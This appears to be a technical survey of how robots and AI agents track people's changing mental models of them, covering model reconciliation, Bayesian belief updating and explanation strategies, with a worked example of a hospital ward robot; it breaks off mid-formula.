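# Tracking a Person's Changing Model of an Agent

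## What is being tracked, and why the estimate goes out of date

People who work alongside a robot or an AI system form a mental model of it, a set of beliefs about what it can do, what goals it pursues, which rules it follows and what it will do next. Psychologists call the ability to attribute such inner states to others "theory of mind", and people readily extend it to machines. They also act on these beliefs. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive in a simulator against a robot car that repeatedly tried to merge into their lane. When the car predictably gave way, the drivers learned to exploit this and yielded less and less over 20 encounters. A machine that has to fit in with people therefore needs to record what they currently believe about it and update that record as their beliefs change.

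*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that patrols a rehabilitation unit and sends alerts to the nurses' phones. Staff there want explanations of things such as closed doors and obstructed paths. Suppose that such a robot reports a door as closed whenever it finds no path into the room. Usually the door is closed, but a linen trolley parked across an open doorway produces the same report. Suppose also that the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to a particular nurse knowing this rule. The nurse and every number attached to her are invented.

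### Three models and two kinds of error

The ward example involves three things that are easy to confuse. The *agent's own model* is the description of its abilities, goals and rules that the robot uses to choose its actions, including the rule about paths. The *person's model* is what the nurse believes about the robot, perhaps that it has a camera trained on each door. The *estimate* is the robot's probability distribution over the nurse's current model. In this simple case, it is 0.2 for "knows the rule" and 0.8 for "does not".

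In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write the agent's own model as $\mathcal{M}^R$, the person's model of the agent as $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, and the agent's approximation of the person's model as $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h$. They add that the agent can carry out any plan its own model allows, whereas the person's model only describes what she expects and may contain plans the agent could never execute. An agent may also need a model of the person's own goals and abilities to help her with her work. This model is separate from its estimate of how she sees the agent, and it can be good even when that estimate is quite mistaken.

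Either the nurse's model of the robot or the robot's model of the nurse can be wrong. If she does believe in the camera, her model is mistaken, but the robot's estimate of 0.2 describes her well, and she needs an explanation. If a colleague told her about the rule last week and the estimate is still 0.2, her model is fine but the estimate is stale. The robot needs fresh evidence about her, and without it will keep attaching an explanation she no longer needs.

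Both errors can occur together, which does more harm. Say the robot explained the rule in spring, raised its estimate to 0.95 and left it there, but the nurse has forgotten the rule. When a trolley blocks a doorway, the robot now sends only "door closed", so she pictures a closed door and nobody goes to look.

The robot's probability estimate is wrong when it does not fit the evidence the robot has or could easily have had. If the robot puts the probability that a nurse knows the rule at 0.2 and the nurse turns out to know it, that alone does not make the estimate wrong, because among many nurses given that estimate, one in five should know the rule.

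### What the estimate is used for

One use of the estimate is to choose behaviour that the person expects. Sreedharan and colleagues call a plan more explicable the closer it is to a plan the person would have predicted from her model of the agent. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must fetch four valuables, A to D, from a burning building. The supervisor expects the shortest route, D, C, A, B. The robot tolerates heat badly, so its best route is C, D, A, B, which avoids a long corridor near the fire but later crosses a short passage beside it. That crossing would puzzle the supervisor if she had just concluded that the robot keeps away from fire. The order C, D, B, A is slightly worse for the robot but puzzles her less, because she has come to expect detours by the time it makes its last one. This order is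 preferable only if the planner accounts for changes in her expectations.

Hanni and Zhang also tested 60 people, who watched a taxi's schedule one pick-up at a time and reported their beliefs about the traffic at each step. They started out believing that traffic was light, when it was heavy. The schedule that best suited their starting belief had a payoff of −2.4. A schedule that allowed for the change in their beliefs had a payoff of 4.2, where the best possible was 5.2, and the people who saw it came to believe that traffic was heavy. The study supports the claim that expectations change within a single task, but only 20 people saw each schedule, and the study measured beliefs about the traffic rather than about the taxi's own rules.

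The estimate also helps the agent choose what to explain. In model reconciliation, the agent explains itself by telling the person which differences between its model and hers make its behaviour puzzling, so it needs some idea of what she believes. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a warehouse employee who wonders why a robot keeps leaving its route to visit a docking station. It would be true to tell her that the station recharges the battery, but this wouldn't help her if she assumes that the battery is full.

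The third use is interpreting instructions. People choose instructions based on what they think the agent will do with them, so an agent that takes an instruction at face value may misread it. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) applies this idea to reward functions, the numerical scores a designer uses to tell an agent which outcomes to seek. The designer starts from expectations, such as states the agent should reach or avoid. She accepts a reward function if every behaviour she thinks it could produce meets those expectations in the world as she believes it to be. The function is misspecified if, in the agent's own model of the task, at least one of the highest-scoring behaviours breaks an expectation.

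Their smallest example has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and one to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it, so any reward function that looks right to her will send the agent to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function that holds in both models, and that the agent should instead try to recover the expectations behind the reward.

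Their algorithm does so by working backwards through the person's model. States that no optimal behaviour in that model would visit become candidates for "avoid", and states that every optimal behaviour would visit become candidates for "reach". The algorithm then looks for a plan in the agent's own model that respects both lists. If no such plan exists, it asks the person about particular states. In five kinds of grid world, this took between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, depending on the domain and grid size. The method guarantees that the resulting plan breaks no expectation. A simplified version of an earlier method, which treats the stated reward as evidence of a true one, broke between roughly one and six expectations per problem.

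However, the questions went to a simulated user, and the guarantee depends on the assumption that the agent already knows the person's model. If the agent uses an outdated version in which the best behaviour passes through some state, it will remove that state from the "avoid" list and never ask about it, even if the person now wants the agent to avoid it.

On the ward, the nurse tells the robot, "Don't alert me about closed doors at night." If she thinks the robot uses "closed" only for closed doors, she wants to hear less about sleeping patients and has said nothing about blocked doorways. If she knows the rule, she has probably accepted that blocked doorways will go unreported too. The robot can only choose between these readings by using its estimate of what she thinks "closed" means.

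### The person's model as a hidden state

The robot cannot observe the nurse's beliefs directly. Engineers treat such quantities as hidden states, which change over time and can be inferred only from indirect evidence. Let $M_t$ be the person's model at time $t$. For the nurse, it has two possible values, "knows the rule" and "does not". In a more complex case, it can be any one of a list of candidate models. Hanni and Zhang build such a list by picking $k$ features of the robot that a person might misunderstand and taking every combination of them, which gives $2^k$ candidates. The estimate $b_t(m)$ is the probability that the person's model is $m$, given everything the agent has recorded up to time $t$.

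Updating the estimate takes two steps. The agent first predicts where the person's model has moved:

$$\bar b_{t+1}(m') = \sum_{m} P(m' \mid m, e_t, o_t, \Delta_t)\; b_t(m)$$

Here $m$ is a model the person may have held before, and $m'$ is one she may hold now. In the time $\Delta_t$ between the two, she may have received an explanation $e_t$ and observed agent behavior $o_t$. The *transition model* $P(m' \mid m, e_t, o_t, \Delta_t)$ is the agent's assumption about how likely she is to move from $m$ to $m'$ given these events and the time elapsed. The sum runs over all possible earlier models $m$, and the bar on $\bar b_{t+1}$ marks an estimate not yet updated on new evidence.

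The agent then corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule when the person does something informative:

$$b_{t+1}(m') = \frac{P(y_{t+1} \mid m', s_{t+1})\;\bar b_{t+1}(m')}{\sum_{m''} P(y_{t+1} \mid m'', s_{t+1})\;\bar b_{t+1}(m'')}$$

The signal $y_{t+1}$ is what the agent sees of the person, such as an action, a question or an answer, and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation in which she produced it. The observation $o_t$, by contrast, is what the person sees of the agent. The term $P(y_{t+1} \mid m', s_{t+1})$ is the probability that someone who held model $m'$ would produce that signal in that situation. The denominator adds up the same product over every candidate model $m''$, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

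Suppose that each week a nurse who does not know the rule has a 0.1 chance of learning it from colleagues, and a nurse who knows it has a 0.05 chance of forgetting it. The prediction step raises the robot's estimate that the nurse knows the rule from 0.2 to $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.27$. The robot then reports a closed door, and the nurse sends a porter to clear the doorway. If nurses who know the rule do this 70% of the time and nurses who don't know it do this 10% of the time, the correction step raises the estimate to $0.189 / (0.189 + 0.073)$, or about 0.72. Without the prediction step, the same action would have raised the estimate to 0.64.

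Much of the earlier work implements only half of this cycle. Hanni and Zhang's robot revises its estimate from the actions it assumes the person has watched, but cannot use the person's behavior to correct it. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, call such methods open-loop and object that they require the robot to know what the person has seen and what she initially believed.

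Brooks and Szafir tested the other half, inferring a person's model from her actions. Participants steered a figure across a grid past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased them. They knew from instructions and a practice round which kind of robot they faced. The method assumed that people mostly choose the moves that look best under their model. From the moves alone, it identified the right model 45.2% of the time, against 25% by chance. It mainly confused the still robot with the goal-directed one, and the random robot with the chaser. People pass close to the still and goal-directed robots and keep clear of the random and chasing ones, so their movements do not distinguish the models within each pair. The signals were weak even though the experimenters had made sure that nobody's model was changing. Brooks and Szafir propose combining the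 two halves in a cycle that predicts the person's model from what she has seen, then corrects the prediction from what she does.

The same recursion can estimate other hidden quantities. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) applies it to a person's intention, with a fixed probability that the intention stays the same from one interval to the next, and *SHARP* (2021) applies it to the parameters of a model of human behaviour. Success in these cases supports the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that anyone can recover a person's beliefs about a robot, which affect her visible behaviour less directly.

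### Why the estimate ages

When no signal arrives, the correction step has nothing to work on and only the prediction remains. Write $p_t$ for the probability that the nurse knows the rule after $t$ weeks without a signal. With the weekly chances above,

$$p_t = \tfrac{2}{3} + \left(p_0 - \tfrac{2}{3}\right) 0.85^{\,t}$$

Starting from 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.42 after four weeks and 0.60 after twelve. A second robot that had good reason to start from 0.9 would fall to 0.79 and then 0.70 over the same period. The gap between the two estimates shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1. By then, what the robots once learned about this particular nurse has almost no effect on their estimates, which depend almost entirely on what the transition model implies about nurses in general.

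An estimate that goes out of date in this sense does not always become less certain. If nurses never forgot the rule, the same calculation would make the robot increasingly certain that she knows it, even with no evidence from her.

When a belief varies by degrees, an estimate of it becomes more uncertain as time passes without new evidence. Mun and colleagues represent a driver's view of the robot car as a number between 0 (assertive) and 1 (defensive) that drifts a little at each time step. With their settings, and ignoring a small chance of a sudden jump, if the belief is known to be exactly 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.07 after one step without evidence and about 0.21 after ten.

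A robot that runs the prediction step still loses information over time, but its estimate reflects the loss. If it skips the step, its estimate is still 0.2 after twelve weeks, when 0.60 would be better. Whether that estimate is stale depends on the decision the robot has to make. If the robot should attach the explanation at either value, the old estimate doesn't lead it to the wrong decision.

A poor transition model is harder to detect, because the estimate keeps changing and so appears to be up to date. Comparing the estimate with the person's actual beliefs would expose the fault, but those beliefs can't be observed. Mun and colleagues therefore checked their tracker of human drivers' beliefs against labels reconstructed afterwards from the recorded driving. They built those labels partly on the same assumptions about belief and behaviour that the tracker uses. The errors were small,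 but they would also have been small if the shared assumptions were wrong.

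## How explanations change a person's model

Explaining is the only way the agent changes a person's model on purpose. The agent knows what it said and when, so the effect of an explanation should be the easiest part of the transition model to write down. The standard method simply assumes that, after an explanation, the person believes exactly what the agent told her.

### Models as sets of features

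Model reconciliation needs both models in a form that a program can compare. Sreedharan and colleagues represent each model as a set of small statements called features. A feature can state that some fact holds at the start, that the goal includes it, that an action requires it, that an action makes it true or false, or that an action has a certain cost. The differences between the two models are the features that appear in only one of the sets.

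An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of edits to the person's model. Each edit adds a feature that the agent's own model contains or removes one that it lacks. The result is the updated model

$$\widehat{\mathcal{M}}^R_h = \mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}$$

The explanation is *complete* if the agent's plan $\pi$ is now as cheap as any plan the person could think of:

$$C(\pi, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}^R_h) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}^R_h}$$

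The left side is the cost of the agent's plan in the updated model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. An explanation is *minimally complete* if no complete explanation has fewer edits.

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a mobile robot that topples easily unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. It has to carry a block to another location, and its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot doesn't need to crouch separately. Suppose that the person watching it lacks three features:

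1. Moving requires a tucked arm.
2. Moving requires a lowered torso.
3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Suppose also that every action costs 1 and that she knows the robot has a separate "crouch" action, which lowers the torso. The plan she expects depends on which features the robot has told her about:

| Features she knows | Cheapest plan in her model | How the robot's plan looks to her |
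|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down | Tucking is a wasted step |
| 1 | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | As expected |
| 1 and 2 | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | The robot has left out a step |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | As expected |

Feature 1 alone is a minimally complete explanation. A program can find it by trying each edit to her model on its own, then every pair of edits, and so on. For each candidate, it computes an optimal plan in the edited model, and it stops when the robot's plan is equally good.

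The third row shows a problem for an agent that explains itself more than once. Suppose that on another day the robot's arm is tucked but its torso is raised. It therefore crouches before moving, and it explains this with feature 2. The earlier plan she had accepted now looks wrong to her. A *monotonic* explanation avoids this because it stays valid whatever the agent explains later. The smallest monotonic explanation of the original plan has two edits, for example features 1 and 3.

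Minimal explanations also leave the two models different. After the person hears feature 1, her model still lacks features 2 and 3, and the robot has to record this to predict what will puzzle her next.

### The 2018 search-and-rescue studies

These definitions came from theory. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of them with people. The test used a mock rescue mission in which a robot inside a damaged building knows which passages are blocked, while a commander outside has an outdated map.

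In the first study, 22 people played the robot and marked corrections on the commander's map to justify 12 plans. Twelve participants only had to show that each plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the two maps. The other 10 also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can therefore produce the explanations that the algorithm searches for, but they did so mainly when asked to be brief. The maps differed in few places and nobody was short of time, so marking every difference took little effort.

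In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They judged whether each plan was the best one or merely a workable one, and could give up a few points for an explanation. Those who asked for one were right about the plans in the large majority of cases. However, the explanation appeared as changes to the map in front of them, so they had little to remember, and they had no particular reason to doubt it. The study therefore shows that people can reason well from a corrected model, but not that they take up corrections they only hear.

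When the plan was already the best on their own map, the participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to a scoring system that rewarded caution and to the effort of checking a plan. So for an agent tracking a person's model, a request for an explanation is only weak evidence that the person's model lacks a feature.

Explanations let the robot keep better plans. Its own best plans had a cost of 5.5 on average and took 2.5 map changes to explain, whereas plans that needed no explanation had a cost of 16.

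### Understood, believed and remembered

In terms of the prediction step, basic model reconciliation uses a deterministic transition model. If the person held model $m$ and the agent gave explanation $e$, she now holds $m + e$ with probability 1. This is a strong assumption because it requires her to notice the explanation, understand it as the agent meant it, believe it, and still remember it when it next matters.

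The ward robot's estimate that the nurse knows its rule about closed doors was 0.2, and it now explains the rule to her. Suppose that a nurse who doesn't know the rule has a 0.8 chance of taking in the explanation, and that a nurse who already knows it still knows it afterwards. The new estimate is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.84$$

The first 0.8 in the second term is the probability that she did not know the rule, and the second 0.8 is the chance of uptake. A robot that assumes full uptake would set the estimate to 1.

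Whether the estimate is 0.84 or 1 has a large effect on what the robot can learn next. As before, nurses who know the rule send a porter 70% of the time, and nurses who don't know it send one 10% of the time. Suppose the robot reports three closed doors that afternoon and she sends nobody to any of them. Each time, Bayes' rule divides the odds that she knows the rule by three. The estimate falls from 0.84 to 0.64, then 0.37, then 0.16, so the robot should explain the rule again.

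The same three events change nothing for the robot that started from 1. It gives "does not know" a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by some number, so it stays at zero. However often the nurse ignores a blocked doorway, this robot will treat her behaviour as one of the 30% of cases in which an informed nurse sends nobody.

Repeating an explanation may not help, because the first attempt may have failed for a reason that still applies, such as a phrase the nurse always misreads or an alert she never opens. If each attempt has an independent 0.8 chance of success, a second explanation raises the estimate from 0.84 to $0.84 + 0.16 \times 0.8$, or about 0.97. But if one uninformed nurse in five can't follow the robot's wording, hearing it again won't help her. The estimate should then stay at 0.84, and a robot that treats the attempts as independent will be too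 confident.

### Explaining in parts

An explanation can fail because it contains too much at once. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) spreads the edits over the course of the plan. The robot compares its own plan with the one the person expects and finds the first action on which they differ. Just before that action, it explains enough to make the two plans agree up to that point, then repeats the process. Fetch would pick up the block without comment and, just before tucking its arm, explain that moving requires a tucked arm.

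This method has three versions. The strictest requires the plans to agree from the first action onwards and chooses edits so that nothing the robot says later makes an earlier action look wrong. The second explains only the next action, on the assumption that a busy person does not look back at earlier ones. The third allows for several plans being equally good in the person's model and requires only that one of them start the same way as the robot's plan.

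To compare these with other ways of explaining, the researchers recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover. The introduction participants received left out several facts, including that the rover has limited storage and that its camera needs calibrating before each picture. Participants reviewed 30 actions and marked any that seemed questionable, while also solving spatial puzzles. Two actions were random insertions, and the other 28 were sound.

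Participants who received a minimally complete explanation all at once judged 80% of the actions correctly and questioned 7.3 of them on average. Participants who received explanations through the three online methods judged 85% to 87% correctly, questioned about five, and reported a lower workload. A fifth group received the minimally complete explanation split at random and spread evenly over the plan. This group did worst, with 75% accuracy and 8.8 questioned actions. Since splitting alone gave worse results than explaining everything at once, the benefit of the online methods came from giving each part when it was needed.

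These numbers are also evidence against full uptake. Only two actions deserved to be questioned, so people who received the complete explanation at the start questioned at least five sound actions on average. By definition, that explanation made the whole plan optimal in the updated model, so a robot that assumed full uptake would have expected no such objections. People may have missed or forgotten parts of the explanation, or had the right facts and failed to work out what followed from them. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers also discarded 56 responses, in similar numbers from each group, because the participants had failed to identify the inserted actions. This removed some of the least attentive people, so uptake could be lower in ordinary use.

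The order of an explanation's parts also matters. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) gives the example of Amy, who suggests a trip to an outlet mall. Her friend Monica replies that the car is ready, then that the rain will soon stop, and finally that it is a holiday and the shops are closed. They end up going to the park. Monica's explanation would have been easier to follow if she had mentioned the holiday first.

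Their method chooses the order that causes the least total change along the way. One way to measure the change is by the cost of Amy's best plan. The outlet trip has a cost of 5, or 1 with a car and good weather. The park has a cost of 10, or 9 with both. In Monica's order, the cost of the best plan falls from 5 to 1 and then rises to 9, for a total change of 12. With the holiday first, it rises from 5 to 10 and then falls to 9, for a total change of 6.

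In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) learned the measure of effort from people instead of choosing it in advance. Participants guided an imaginary person out of a damaged building by reporting one hazard at a time, and an algorithm inferred what determined the order they chose. It predicted 23 of 27 human responses on new scenarios. In a second task, set in a maze-like nuclear plant, the order depended strongly on how much each fact changed the listener's plan (two measures of this had weights of 0.44 and 0.46) and hardly at all on the change in the plan's cost (0.04).

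The researchers conclude that people revise their plans while they are still hearing an explanation. If they are right, the agent should update its estimate of the person's model after each part. A nurse who walks away halfway through holds a different model from one who stayed to the end. But the evidence is indirect, because the participants who chose the orders were giving explanations, not receiving them.

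A further test put new participants inside the plant. After hearing about the hazards in the learned order, 26 of 27 found the correct plan, compared with 41 of 48 who heard about them in random order and 8 of 12 who heard about them in order of distance from the start. The learned-order group also reported the lowest workload. However, the groups were small and very uneven in size, and the difference between one failure in 27 and seven in 48 could easily be due to chance.

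*Order Matters* also includes a transition model, $P(M' \mid M, f)$, for when the robot explains feature $f$, which allows for the possibility that the person may not fully take in the explanation. But the experiments measured the order of facts, workload and success at the task, so they don't provide a figure to replace the 0.8.

### Confidence and trust

A person can understand an explanation perfectly and still doubt it. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, allow for this by asking her how far she trusts each argument the agent gives. They convert the trust rating $\tau(A)$ for argument $A$ into a probability $p(A)$ by solving

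$$\tau(A) = \frac{p(A)^{\gamma}}{\left(p(A)^{\gamma} + (1-p(A))^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The formula comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of this distortion. With $\gamma = 0.7$, a trust rating of 0.7 becomes a probability of 0.83, and a rating of 0.2 becomes 0.13.

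The agent then redistributes probability over the candidate models:

$$P'(m) = \begin{cases} p(A)\,\dfrac{P(m)}{\sum_{n \models A} P(n)} & \text{if } m \text{ is consistent with } A \\[2ex] (1-p(A))\,\dfrac{P(m)}{\sum_{n \not\models A} P(n)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sum in the upper line runs over the models that agree with the argument, and the sum in the lower line over those that don't. In the worked example, one of four equally likely models agrees with the argument. The person's trust translates into a probability of 0.62, so that model's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.62 and the other three share the remaining 0.38. When the person replies with her own argument, the agent applies the same rule, using the certainty she expresses in it.

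Unlike the uptake calculation for the nurse, this rule sets the total probability of the models that agree with the argument to $p(A)$, whatever that total was before. If the nurse's rating of the explanation converts to 0.8, the robot's estimate becomes 0.8 whether it began at 0.2 or at 0.95. The uptake calculation would raise 0.2 to 0.84 and 0.95 to 0.99.

An uptake probability of 0.8 means that a nurse who does not know the rule has an 80% chance of learning it from the explanation. Her rating measures how convinced she is once she has heard the explanation, so it makes the robot's earlier guess about her largely irrelevant. The robot should use such a rating when it receives one. If it sends its explanation to a phone and gets no reply, it has only the uptake probability to use.

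A drawback of Tang and colleagues' approach is that a single distribution has to represent both the person's doubts and the agent's ignorance. An estimate of 0.5 could mean that the nurse is undecided about the rule, or that the robot has no idea what she thinks. The robot should give her better reasons in the first case and ask her a question in the second.

Tang and colleagues tested the rule on 143 people, who discussed with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. Participants rated their trust in each of the assistant's arguments, picked a counterargument from a list, and ranked four views of the venue from most to least likely. The correlation between this ranking and the one the researchers' method predicted was at least 0.75 in 55% of cases, against 46% to 50% for three simpler methods. With four items and no ties, a rank correlation that high means that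 the two rankings were identical or differed only by one swap of neighbouring items, which would happen by chance about 17% of the time. The method clearly does better than chance, but it still often gets the order wrong.

In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025), the same researchers fitted the conversion from confidence to probability separately for each of 184 people. Parameters learned from three rounds of conversation predicted a person's ranking in the fourth round better than those learned from one or two. Personal parameters also did somewhat better than shared ones in rounds two to four, but not detectably better in round five. The personalised method was no better than the plain update rule, which has no conversion, at estimating how strongly people believed particular arguments. Most of the method's success thus seems to come from asking people how confident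 they are, and only a little from modelling how each person uses the scale.

Both experiments concerned beliefs about a venue, not about the assistant itself. Both also relied on a rating after every argument, which a nurse on a busy shift is unlikely to provide. Each rating applies to a whole argument, so a low one doesn't show which step she doubts. She might doubt that a trolley can block the robot's path, or she might accept this but doubt that the robot would then report a closed door.

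The 2024 experiment is another reason not to treat uptake as a constant. Average trust rose from 0.51 to 0.63 among people who stopped after two rounds, and from 0.51 to 0.66 among those who continued to a third. The arguments varied in strength, so the assistant may have made stronger ones later. But if people come to trust an agent's explanations as they get used to it, a fixed uptake of 0.8 will be too high for the first explanation or too low for later ones.

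### Changes beyond the explanation

A person who fully accepts an explanation may still not revise their model in the way the agent intended. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues studied this with everyday scenarios in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025). In a typical problem, new information (a certain person is concentrating well) conflicts with a general rule (worried people find it difficult to concentrate) and a fact (this person is worried). People can restore consistency by giving up the fact or changing the rule.

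In the first experiment, 62 people explained such conflicts in their own words, and 83% of the classifiable explanations implied a change to the rule. In the second, 60 people received an explanation (for example, that some people have good ways of coping with worry) and said which beliefs they would keep, drop or alter. Of the revisions, 86% were "non-minimal", which usually meant changing the rule.

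That label is open to objection. The researchers count a change to a rule as larger than a change to a fact because a rule supports many conclusions, but they acknowledge that a standard formal theory of belief revision treats dropping either one as equally acceptable. The explanations in the second experiment also described exceptions to the rule, so people who changed the rule were following the explanation. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), an earlier report on this line of work, addresses part of the objection by showing that people changed more than one statement on average, even when a change to any single statement counted as minimal.

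The third experiment provides the most direct evidence. The researchers replaced each general rule with four specific instances and asked another 60 people which statements they would change. In the simplest problems, people needed to change one of six statements and changed 2.14 on average. In the next type, they needed to change one of ten and changed 2.87. In the most complex type, they needed to change at most two of ten and changed 3.81. Across all the problems, 67% of revisions went beyond the minimum.

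People, then, do not usually make the smallest change that removes the conflict. An agent may still want to use minimally complete explanations to keep what it says brief, but this finding undermines the next step, in which the agent adds exactly those edits to its estimate of the person's model and leaves every other feature unchanged. The scenarios did not involve robots. Vasileiou and colleagues also told participants in the second experiment that the explanation came from a trustworthy source, so the results concern what people do with an explanation they accept, not how often they accept one.

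The extra changes may be correct. If coping strategies allow one worried person to concentrate, they may well help others. On the ward, a nurse who learns that the robot infers closed doors from missing paths may decide that it infers obstructed corridors too. She could be right, but if the robot detects obstructions directly, the explanation has led her to a false belief as well as a true one.

The robot can allow for this by adding a third candidate model, "knows the rule but distrusts the corridor reports". Suppose that, of the nurses who do not know the rule, 60% learn only the rule, 20% learn it and begin to distrust the corridor reports, and 20% learn nothing. If the robot starts with probabilities of 0.2 for "knows the rule" and 0.8 for "does not know it", its estimates after the explanation are 0.68 for "knows the rule", 0.16 for "knows it but distrusts the corridor reports" and 0.16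 for "does not know it". The chance that the nurse knows the rule is still 0.84. A robot with only the original two candidates would also get 0.84, but it could not represent a nurse who has begun to ignore its corridor alerts.

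## How watching and using the agent changes a person's model

People also learn about an agent from what they happen to see it do. Suppose the nurse gets an alert on her phone that a door is closed just as she walks past and sees it open, with a linen trolley across the doorway. She may work out that the robot infers a door is closed when it can't find a path through, or she may decide that its sensors are malfunctioning. The robot can't tell which conclusion she has drawn.

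To predict how watching or using it will change a person's model of it, the agent needs an assumption about how people learn from what they observe. The standard assumption is that people infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, roughly by Bayes' rule.

### The Bayesian observer

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, apply this assumption to the passenger of a self-driving car. The car maximises a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other cars, its acceleration and its progress towards its goal. Write $\theta$ for the list of weights. The passenger doesn't know the weights, but she starts with some beliefs $P(\theta)$ about them. After watching the car drive the routes $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ in $n$ traffic situations, she believes

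$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

$P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$ is how likely she thinks a car with weights $\theta$ is to drive that route, and $\propto$ means that the right side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Engineers call this calculation inverse reinforcement learning and normally use it to have a machine infer what a person wants, but here the person infers the car's weights.

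The formula implies that a passenger learns very little from most driving. On an empty motorway, a cautious car and an aggressive one both keep to their lane at the speed limit. Every $\theta$ then makes the route equally likely, so her beliefs don't change. She learns much more when the car has to merge next to another vehicle, because a cautious car brakes and an aggressive one speeds up.

A robot with a camera on each door and a robot that looks for paths would both report a closed door on the ward. As with the empty motorway, even a hundred such reports don't help the nurse work out which kind she works with. It does help when a trolley blocks an open doorway and the robot reports the door closed. Suppose she gives the path rule a probability of 0.1 and the camera 0.9, and thinks a camera would mistake an open doorway for a closed door one time in 20. If the path rule always produces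 this report, its probability rises to $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05)$, or 0.69. But if the path rule has never occurred to her, its probability is zero, and she will blame the camera however many trolleys she sees.

The robot doesn't know which of these nurses it is dealing with, so it has to use an average. Suppose that a nurse who doesn't know the rule has a 0.3 chance of inferring it from one such event, and that a nurse who knows it still knows it afterwards. The robot had explained the rule and put its estimate at 0.84. The new estimate is

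$$0.84 + 0.16 \times 0.3 = 0.888$$

The calculation assumes that she saw both the alert and the doorway. If the robot puts the probability of that at only 0.5, her chance of learning the rule falls to 0.15 and the estimate rises only to 0.864.

### What people infer from a car's driving

A perfect Bayesian observer would rule out any $\theta$ for which the route they saw was not exactly the best one. In the driving simulator that Huang and colleagues used, one well-chosen example was enough to eliminate every wrong set of weights. Real passengers can't judge routes that precisely, so Huang and colleagues also tried less exact observers. Let $d$ be the distance between the route the observer saw and the best route for $\theta$. One kind of observer keeps $\theta$ if $d$ is below a cut-off. Another never rules out any $\theta$, but gives each one a likelihood proportional to $e^{-\lambda d}$,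 where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the likelihood falls with distance.

The distance can be the reward the car would lose, under $\theta$, by taking the observed route, or the average physical gap between the two routes. It can also depend only on whether the routes follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead of the other car or behind it.

Huang and colleagues tested which type of observer people resemble. They recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched examples that suited one type of observer. Then, in each of six new situations, they chose which of four routes matched the car's style and rated their confidence. Greater confidence raised the score for a correct answer and lowered it for a wrong one.

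The examples that worked best came from the observer with a cut-off on physical distance. They beat the single example that a perfect observer would need (p = 0.025), but most of the other approximations did little better than that single example. The researchers chose the cut-off observer for this comparison because it had performed best, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

People's performance depended on whether they had seen both strategies for a type of situation. Those who had seen the car merge ahead but never behind tended to assume that it always merged ahead. In situations that called for merging behind, they did worse than people who had seen neither strategy. The number of examples people saw had almost no correlation with their performance (0.03).

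In a follow-up, examples that suited the best observer and also covered every strategy taught people more than eight randomly chosen situations did (p = 0.049). Neither property was enough on its own. Huang and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone does not describe how people extrapolate. They suggest that people may first guess which strategy the car will use and then think about the details.

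Watching an agent can make a person's model of it less accurate. A nurse who has seen a robot use "closed door" only at closed doors may wrongly conclude that it never uses the phrase for anything else. An agent that estimates the person's model will miss this kind of change if its transition model only allows observation to move people towards the truth.

### How far people move when evidence arrives

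The Bayesian observer also predicts the size of each change. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this prediction with 240 people. Each person completed ten trials in each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. On every trial they saw an answer from a simulated AI system, decided whether to use it and found out whether it was right. They then rated how likely the system was to be right in future.

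The benchmark treats the person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier cases. If she starts with a belief $p_0$ worth $S$ cases, then after $c$ correct answers and $f$ failures she should believe

$$p = \frac{S p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

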